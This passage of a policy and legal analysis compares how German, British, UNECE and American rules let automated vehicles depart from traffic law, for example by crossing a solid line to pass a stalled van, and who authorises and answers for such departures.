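Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about a similar case. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, and most were from the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The interviewees watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The road had a double yellow line and no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane was empty. The passenger had an important meeting to get to.

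Only one expert, who was also the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. The paper cites six others who thought it should overtake. They argued that following would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and perhaps make the cyclist nervous. Some experts thought overtaking was safer, while others gave safety as a reason the car *would* stay behind.

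The interviewers asked what would happen next, and only some of the experts went on to say what ought to happen, so this result doesn't mean that 17 out of 18 favoured crossing. Several expected the passenger to take control and overtake, which is impossible in a driverless taxi. The description also omits how far ahead the car could see, which heavily affects the safety of the manoeuvre.

Suryana and colleagues derived a framework from the interviews that puts safety first, followed by considerations such as efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Obeying traffic rules is "conditional" and may give way when it conflicts with these priorities. A developer who took this literally could let a car cross a double line to avoid irritating a passenger. Interviews with 18 people are weak support for that much latitude, and the interviewee who knew the law best disagreed with the idea.

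### Private laws and repeated departures

D'Amato and colleagues did not want programmers to choose which laws a car follows, but a hidden weight lets programmers do that. A 500-point penalty for crossing a double line in effect amends the traffic code so that the ban lapses after 500 seconds. If the penalty sits among thousands of other parameters, programmers make this change without any legislator voting for it or any pedestrian knowing about it.

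Rankings are easier to inspect than weights, and Censi and colleagues agree that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. But publishing the order of the rules would not fully reveal how the car will behave, because that also depends on how the engineer scores each violation and on thresholds such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle. Censi and colleagues suggest learning that clearance from data to match the local driving culture, and argue that the safety rules at the top would keep this from ever compromising safety. That seems too optimistic, because passing distance affects safety. If local drivers pass parked cars with 30 cm to spare, a car that learned from them would leave little room for an opening door.

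A company that programs its cars with a hard constraint against crossing the line also replaces the public rule with its own if state law lets cars cross it to pass an obstruction.

Another objection is that a departure meant for rare cases could become routine. A human driver who crosses a double line makes one decision, but software repeats the same decision across a fleet. Suppose 4,000 cars each meet one blocked lane a day and cross whenever their planner judges it safe. They would make nearly 1.5 million crossings a year, and if the planner misjudged one in 10,000, about 146 of them would be dangerous. Some respondents to the Law Commission similarly feared that any tolerance for speeding would become the real speed limit.

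Repetition also makes the problem easier to find and correct. A company can log every time its cars cross a double line, along with the reason and the length of clear road the car detected, whereas nobody counts how often human drivers do it. Zoox found its unnecessary crossings this way and changed the software for the whole fleet. This works only if someone reviews the logs and has a reason to act on them.

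### What learned planners copy

A planner trained on human driving may cross double lines even though nobody programmed it to. Manas and colleagues point out that such models reflect how often the drivers in their training data obeyed or broke the rules. The model that often drove too fast on icy roads, for instance, was trained on experts who sometimes did the same. Such a network has no 500-point penalty for a regulator to read. If many drivers in its training data pulled round a van after ten seconds, it will probably do much the same, but it may not have learned how far ahead those drivers checked the road.

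*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test of 20 automated driving systems from leading research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic, and a monitor compared their paths with traffic law. Seventeen of the 20 systems broke the rules on lane markings, for example by driving over a double yellow line, moving into another lane where a solid white line forbade it, or driving along on top of a broken line.

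That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that the cars had copied people. The figure counts the systems that broke the lane rules, not how often each one broke them. The paper attributes some of the violations to the fact that many systems represent other road users as physical objects, without representing who has priority. It recommends that planners distinguish where a car can physically go from where it can legally go.

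One way to program a vehicle to depart from a rule is to put a run-time monitor around the learned planner. Reed and colleagues describe a similar hybrid, in which a layer of human-written rules supervises the network. That layer must include the law's exceptions as well as its prohibitions, or it will keep the car behind a stalled van even where the law allows it to pass.

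## Who may authorise a departure and who answers for it

Rulebooks and run-time monitors can carry out a decision about crossing a double line, but someone needs the authority to make it. In Germany, a human approves the manoeuvre while the car waits. Britain plans to judge a car by how likely it is to break the rules. American authorities mostly step in afterwards, with tickets, restrictions and recalls.

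### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany legalised driverless cars in operating areas that the authorities have approved. If such a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires it to put itself into a minimal risk condition. The federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed this section in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The parliamentary transport committee tightened the definition of a minimal risk condition in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The car must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights.

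A person known as the technical supervisor can then get it moving again. If a driverless car meets the stalled van on a German road with a solid centre line, the procedure is as follows:

1. The car stops behind the van with its hazard lights on.
2. It proposes one or more ways to continue, such as passing the van in the oncoming lane, and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to release it.
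4. If the supervisor releases the manoeuvre, the car carries it out by itself.

The Bundesregierung explained the bill with almost the same example, an obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round it one after another. The Bundesregierung expected that early driverless cars would not always manage this alone. Its other examples were a traffic light stuck on red and a crashed vehicle that a car can pass only in the oncoming lane.

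The supervisor doesn't steer the car or watch it constantly, and may look after several cars at once, but must be ready to respond whenever one of them sends a request. Section 1f requires the supervisor to release a proposed manoeuvre if the data allow an assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. A supervisor who leaves a car behind the van out of caution, although crossing is plainly safe, is therefore neglecting a duty. The Bundestag's committee added the safety condition and an explicit duty to assess the proposal. The conditions for release do not require the manoeuvre to be lawful.

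The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre, which the car must check. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it and stay in the minimal risk condition. The supervisor and the car can therefore each catch a dangerous crossing, but both rely largely on the car's sensors. In Austin, a Waymo car had to ask its remote staff about a school bus's signals, so it could not easily have noticed that their answer was wrong.

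A blocked view limits the supervisor too. If the car has pulled up close behind the van and can see only 55 m of the oncoming lane, its cameras show the supervisor no more than that. Oncoming traffic also changes from second to second, so the car still has to choose when to pull out. The supervisor is more useful for questions whose answers stay the same for a minute or two, such as whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue.

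The government's explanation excludes emergencies, meaning sudden problems that the car must resolve while driving, and the car has to handle these alone. When a cyclist falls in front of a car, for example, there is no time to ask anyone. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), known as the AFGBV, sets out the detailed rules for these vehicles. It requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody else. In emergencies, the German rules are thus close to the Exceptional Driving Principles of D'Amato and colleagues, but they also provide for a car that is merely stuck.

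### Whether a release makes the manoeuvre lawful

The 2021 bill changed the Road Traffic Act and the law on compulsory insurance, but not the ban on crossing a solid line. Sections 1d to 1f don't state that a release suspends a traffic rule. In its explanation of the bill, the German government wrote that the supervisor's task includes releasing manoeuvres that would break a rule in the abstract but are permissible in the particular situation. Elsewhere it described going round the obstacle as only a supposed breach of the rules.

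If the supervisor's release makes the crossing lawful, a company employee has a power much like a police officer's when directing traffic. If it doesn't, the car commits an infraction by carrying out a manoeuvre that the Act required the supervisor to release. A court would probably try to avoid punishing anyone for that, and the government's explanation would help it do so. But the explanation has less authority than the statute, and lawmakers could have removed the doubt by stating in the Act whether a release makes the crossing lawful.

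The doubt matters for the kind of proof Rizaldi and Althoff proposed. Their checker would detect that the car crossed a solid line and mark the whole trace as non-compliant. Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of releases and any commands the car received from outside, so a better checker could take the release into account. It could class the crossing as a *mitigated* violation, as Sartor and colleagues' program does when an ambulance passes a red light.

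These records also make it fairly easy to find out who approved a bad crossing. The federal motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, can obtain the data and the supervisor's name from the keeper. The committee gave injured people a right to the stored data if they need it for a claim. The keeper must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks and, according to the government, will usually also be liable for that person's fault. This adds little for most victims, since German keepers owe compensation even when they are not at fault, but it could affect how carefully an employer trains its staff.

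The penalty a supervisor would face is less clear. The AFGBV's list of finable offences includes operating a car without approval and withholding documents from the authorities. It doesn't include releasing a dangerous manoeuvre or failing to release a safe one, so any penalty for those would have to come from other law.

### Qualifications, delay and little practice

The supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Anyone with more than three penalty points counts as unreliable. It is not obvious why judging whether a van has broken down requires an engineering qualification, and a driving instructor might do it better. The AFGBV softens the requirement by letting the supervisor use assistants with at least three years' experience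 in the traffic or motor sector. Assistants who have a driving licence and receive annual training can also release manoeuvres.

Before ending a car's minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and must document the result. For a car behind a van, this might take a minute. But if the stopped car endangers the safety or easy flow of traffic, someone must remove it from the road immediately and the investigation comes afterwards.

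Removing a stopped car may be slow. A car without a steering wheel can leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates this. If a defect caused the stop, a human has to drive the car until it is repaired. The AFGBV allows manual remote control from outside the car only at walking pace and from no more than 6 m away, so somebody has to travel to the scene. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since 2025. According to *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service, this ordinance allows a person at a distance to take control of an autonomous vehicle. Having a remote driver makes it simpler to establish who was driving, but that driver would see the road through the same cameras.

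The authorities can also keep cars away from places where they would get stuck. The Bundesregierung explained that if a car can't obey certain rules at a particular spot, the authorities should leave that spot out of its operating area, and it gave level crossings without barriers as a possible example. A shopping street where delivery vans block the lane beside a solid line every morning might also qualify. Excluding such places doesn't help with an unforeseeable breakdown, and under the AFGBV the authorities must disregard unforeseeable circumstances when they assess an area. But a fleet that keeps blocking roads could lose its licence, because the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt must revoke the licence if the cars' operation could impair the safety and easy flow of traffic.

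In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, a German digital industry association, asks lawmakers to let a company, and not only an individual, serve as technical supervisor. It argues that an organisation with clearly assigned roles could handle larger fleets. The government considered and rejected this idea in 2021 because it feared that a company's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties.

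A large control room works in shifts, so naming one engineer as responsible for everything in it seems artificial. But when the supervisor is a company, an employee who refuses to authorise a risky manoeuvre cannot cite a duty of their own. Lawmakers could make the company responsible for staffing and training while keeping a named person responsible for each authorisation.

They have not done so yet. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026), allows cars with European Union type approval to operate under section 1e but does not change the release procedure. Parliament's version, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), also amended the AFGBV, but only its section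 on test permits. Under such a permit, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt can exempt a car from section 1e, including the duty to stop before breaking a traffic rule. The possible exemptions do not include the traffic code itself, so the test car would still not be allowed to cross the line.

Nobody knows how well the German procedure works at scale, because few people have used it. *Autonomes Fahren* found that manufacturers had not introduced driverless systems in Germany in significant numbers, although many cities were running public transport trials and some manufacturers planned robotaxis for 2026. Trials under a test permit reveal little about remote releases, because the supervisor has to be on site and the operator has to monitor the car constantly.

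### Britain's "acceptably low risk"

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must be satisfied that a car can travel autonomously, safely and legally before it may be sold or used as self-driving. The Act doesn't require a human to approve each departure from traffic law. A car travels legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, so Parliament accepted that authorised cars will sometimes break the rules. This standard is more realistic than the promise in Rizaldi and Althoff's paper, which depends on a car that always complies.

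Under the Act, a car commits an infraction if, while its self-driving feature is engaged, it does anything that would be an offence if a person were in control, or that would make someone liable to a penalty charge under traffic law. This covers more than the specific rules of the road, because careless driving is also an offence in Britain. A car that kept to the speed limit and had a green light could still commit an infraction by driving at a pedestrian in plain view. A proof that a car complies with British law would have to include the standard of care that the five formulas left out.

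The imaginary driver has no provable state of mind. This avoids arguments about what software intended, but it also means that a car could hardly commit an offence such as wilfully obstructing a road, even if its designers knew that it would block the road. A defence that depends on what the driver believed, as necessity often does, might be just as hard to apply. If so, a car that swerved across a line to miss a cyclist would depend on an exception in the rule itself. The British double-line regulations have one for avoiding accidents, but many other rules don't.

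The stalled van causes little trouble under this Act, because the same regulations let any driver cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when this is necessary and safe. The car commits no infraction by doing what a human driver could lawfully do, so its operator needs no special permission.

A traffic light stuck on red is harder. If the car eventually drives through, it probably commits an infraction, and the definition doesn't distinguish this from running a working light. A company could still program the car to do it, reasoning that a few sensible violations leave the overall risk acceptably low, and the regulator could choose not to penalise them. This gives the car more freedom than it has in Germany but returns the decision to the manufacturer, which D'Amato and colleagues wanted to avoid.

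Two kinds of company can be responsible for an infraction. The *authorised self-driving entity* answers to the government for the vehicle and its self-driving features. If the journey has no passenger who could take over, the *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* that oversees it is also responsible. The Act lets the government impose civil and regulatory sanctions on these companies. It also counts software, and any electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with the vehicle, as part of the vehicle's equipment, so a company can't easily treat a fault in its control room as separate from the car.

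All this is still a plan. The section containing these definitions had not come into force by 20 July 2026, and the government had not yet settled the safety principles it will use to assess cars.

### The draft safety principles

In June 2026 the British government published ten draft principles in a Department for Transport consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Under Principle 1, self-driving cars should drive "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code". The paper mentions speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions, but no exceptions.

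Principle 1 includes the whole Highway Code, so it goes further than the law does for human drivers, who commit no offence merely by ignoring one of the Code's "should" rules. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and must report each year on how well the fleet meets them. But a car cannot break the principles, so an officer who sees one ignore a piece of advice in the Code would have no breach of Principle 1 to record, though the regulator might consider the incident when deciding whether to investigate.

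The draft does not specify how often a car may break the law. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target for safety, partly because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant crash figures. That is a good reason not to set a crash target, but it applies much less to infractions, which are far more common. If a car commits one infraction per 1,000 miles, a trial of 100,000 miles would produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Deciding what to count is harder. The Act's definition puts a parking penalty and a red-light offence in the same category, so a single rate would not distinguish a car that stops in the wrong place from one that endangers people.

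The government proposes that cars be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which it describes as a higher standard than an average driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. Similarly, under Principle 10, a company that uses human driving data to show that its car is safe should use data from sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers. A manufacturer could not defend a planner's rolling stops by saying that most people do the same.

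None of the ten principles concerns keeping traffic moving. A car that stopped behind every obstacle and waited for help could do well on law, control, hazards and predictability while causing long queues. The test may make up for this. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and examiners in Britain can mark a learner down for undue hesitation. If the version for self-driving cars also counts undue hesitation as a fault, it would at least penalise a car that sits behind a van it could lawfully pass.

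The Law Commission of England and Wales had earlier asked which departures people would accept, including mounting the kerb, speeding and edging forward through pedestrians in the car's way. Edging forward is harder to justify than crossing an empty lane, because it works only if the pedestrians think the car might touch them. But if a car never does it, people who have learned that it will always stop can hold it up indefinitely.

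Parliament chose a general standard instead of turning the responses into a list of permitted departures. The standard can cover situations that nobody asked about, but an engineer can't determine from it whether a departure is permitted in any of them.

### International rules

Germany's technical supervisor exists partly because of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty from which Rizaldi and Althoff took their rules. The German government explained that the convention allows driverless cars only if a person can deactivate the system. It relied on a 2018 recommendation, from the United Nations forum that deals with the treaty, that allows this person to be outside the car at any distance. German lawmakers also gave this person the power to let the car continue.

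The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which also produced Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. In June 2026 the Department for Transport said the regulation had not yet been adopted and expected it to take effect in early 2027 if it was. The draft requires these systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

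A safety case would be a sensible place to justify a programmed departure. Before the car reaches the public, a manufacturer could state that it crosses a solid line to pass an obstacle, give the length of clear road it requires and show test results. An approval authority could then reject a margin it thought too small. But approving the vehicle's safety would not change a country's traffic code. In Germany, a careful and competent driver might well go round the van on a straight, empty road, but would still have no exception in the traffic code to rely on.

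### Tickets, notices and recalls in the United States

In most American states, the authorities respond after an ADS breaks a rule, much as they do with a human driver. Parking offences fit this approach well because the ticket goes with the vehicle, which has an owner. But a ticket can be a weak deterrent. If an illegal stop to let out a passenger carries a $100 fine and officers notice one in fifty, the expected cost is $2 a stop. Casey expects companies to minimise their liability, and a company that does so may decide to keep stopping there.

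Moving violations are more awkward because traffic laws assume that a car has a driver. California's rules of July 2026 address this by letting the police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice determines who has to respond, but not whether the car had a good reason to break the rule. A car that carefully crossed a double line to pass a stalled van could receive the same kind of notice as one that ran a red light.

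Regulators put pressure on manufacturers mainly through their power over permits. A traffic fine means little to a company with thousands of cars, but California's freeway ban took a whole class of roads away from Waymo at once. Control over permits also gives the state some room to overlook a sensible departure from traffic law. However, manufacturers cannot count on that leniency in advance, so it is a poor basis for designing software.

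Federal regulators can also treat a programmed infraction as a defect. In 2022 Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll slowly through some stop signs when it detected nobody nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but Tesla had programmed the behaviour into a fleet. It had to change the software even though the human behind the wheel was still legally the driver and could have been ticketed.

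The recall is a strong warning against making cars copy common human infractions, but it is less relevant to the stalled van. A federal defect has to involve an unreasonable risk to safety. Rolling through a stop sign removes a protection for a pedestrian whom the sensors may have missed, while crossing an empty lane with 250 m of clear road creates a much smaller risk. Zoox's recall is closer to the van's situation, but it concerned unnecessary crossings. A manufacturer that programmed careful crossings in California would still take a legal risk, because it would have to admit that its cars broke state law by design.

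### How the designs compare

The table shows how each approach applies to the stalled van, assuming the car has a clear view and Britain brings its Act into force unchanged.

| | Who decides that the car may cross | How long the car waits | Who answers to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The technical supervisor | Until the supervisor releases the manoeuvre | The keeper and the supervisor |
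| Britain | The car, under an exception for all drivers | Until the oncoming lane is clear | The self-driving entity and any licensed operator |
| California | Nobody, unless signs or the police direct traffic across | Until the van moves or help arrives | The manufacturer |

Germany has the clearest record of who made the decision, but its procedure depends on how quickly people respond. Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 cars and needs two minutes to release each one. A single car stuck behind a van waits a tolerable two minutes. If a fault leaves signals across a district stuck on red and all 20 cars stop, the last one waits 40 minutes. The San Francisco power cut caused a similar backlog even though the cars were allowed to proceed. Hiring more supervisors shortens the wait, but they must also be paid on ordinary days, when most of them would have nothing to do.

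A company could reduce the supervisor's workload by allowing several cars to be released at once. If ten cars were waiting at the same failed signal, the supervisor could assess the junction once and let each car choose its own gap. It is unclear whether the German text permits this, because it refers to one vehicle and its data. Releasing the cars together would also mean that one mistaken judgement could cause ten dangerous manoeuvres.

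Britain's approach is faster because nobody has to answer a request, and it holds a company responsible for the whole pattern of its cars' driving. It is weaker on individual cases. If a car makes one bad crossing in a year, the company can reply that its overall risk was acceptably low, and the Act doesn't give a figure to settle the argument. The regulator would need the car's logs to tell a justified departure from a mistake. Germany's rules on what the keeper must store would be worth copying, even without adopting its supervisor.

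California's approach is the simplest to enforce and the most likely to leave a car stranded in traffic with no move that its rules permit. The state has made it easier for officials to clear driverless cars from an area, but that helps only after a blockage is serious enough for someone to call. The first car behind the van still has no lawful way to prevent the blockage.

A police officer on the scene can authorise a departure under any of these systems. The AFGBV requires driverless cars to recognise officers' signals and instructions, and Britain's draft Principle 8 would have them respond safely to the emergency services and other authorised officials. If an officer waves a car across the line, the car doesn't need a supervisor's approval. But the car must be able to tell an officer from a passer-by in a reflective jacket, and usually no officer is present when a van has stalled.

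### Changing the traffic code instead

All of these procedures partly work around rules that lawmakers could rewrite. The German government described driving round an obstacle beside a solid line as the ordinary, cooperative way to deal with it. If it considers this acceptable, the obvious remedy is an exception for everyone, like the ones in Britain and the Uniform Vehicle Code. The self-driving car could then pass the van without authorisation, and the human drivers behind it could lawfully follow.

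Lawmakers may hesitate because some human drivers would abuse the exception or misjudge the distance. They could therefore limit the exception to automated driving systems and set conditions that a machine can measure. German law already contains some numerical requirements. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's regulation requires cars to assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², and to stay more than three seconds from a collision with anyone they must give way to. A company must justify and document any departure from the three-second figure.

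The same margin would work for the van. If the car is doing 8 m/s and an oncoming car is doing 14 m/s, they approach each other at 22 m/s, so a three-second margin is 66 m. The manoeuvre itself needs another 110 m of clear road at those speeds. A rule could let the car cross the line only if it can see at least 176 m, or further where traffic is faster. A human driver couldn't judge that distance reliably, but a regulator could test whether the car does.

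This would answer the objection that programmers are writing private laws, because the legislature would publish the threshold and could change it. But if the rule applied only to machines, drivers behind the car would see it cross a line that they may not cross, and some would follow without the view that made its crossing safe. The rule would also need an accurate definition of an obstacle, or the car would use its permission to overtake queues of traffic.

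No legislature can list every case in advance. A traffic light that fails on red is easy to foresee, and the code could specify how long a driver must wait before treating it as broken. It is harder to write a rule for a street where a burst water pipe has washed away one lane, and there it may be worth waiting for a supervisor who can look at the scene. If the code covered the common obstacles, supervisors would have fewer other requests to handle when such a case arose.
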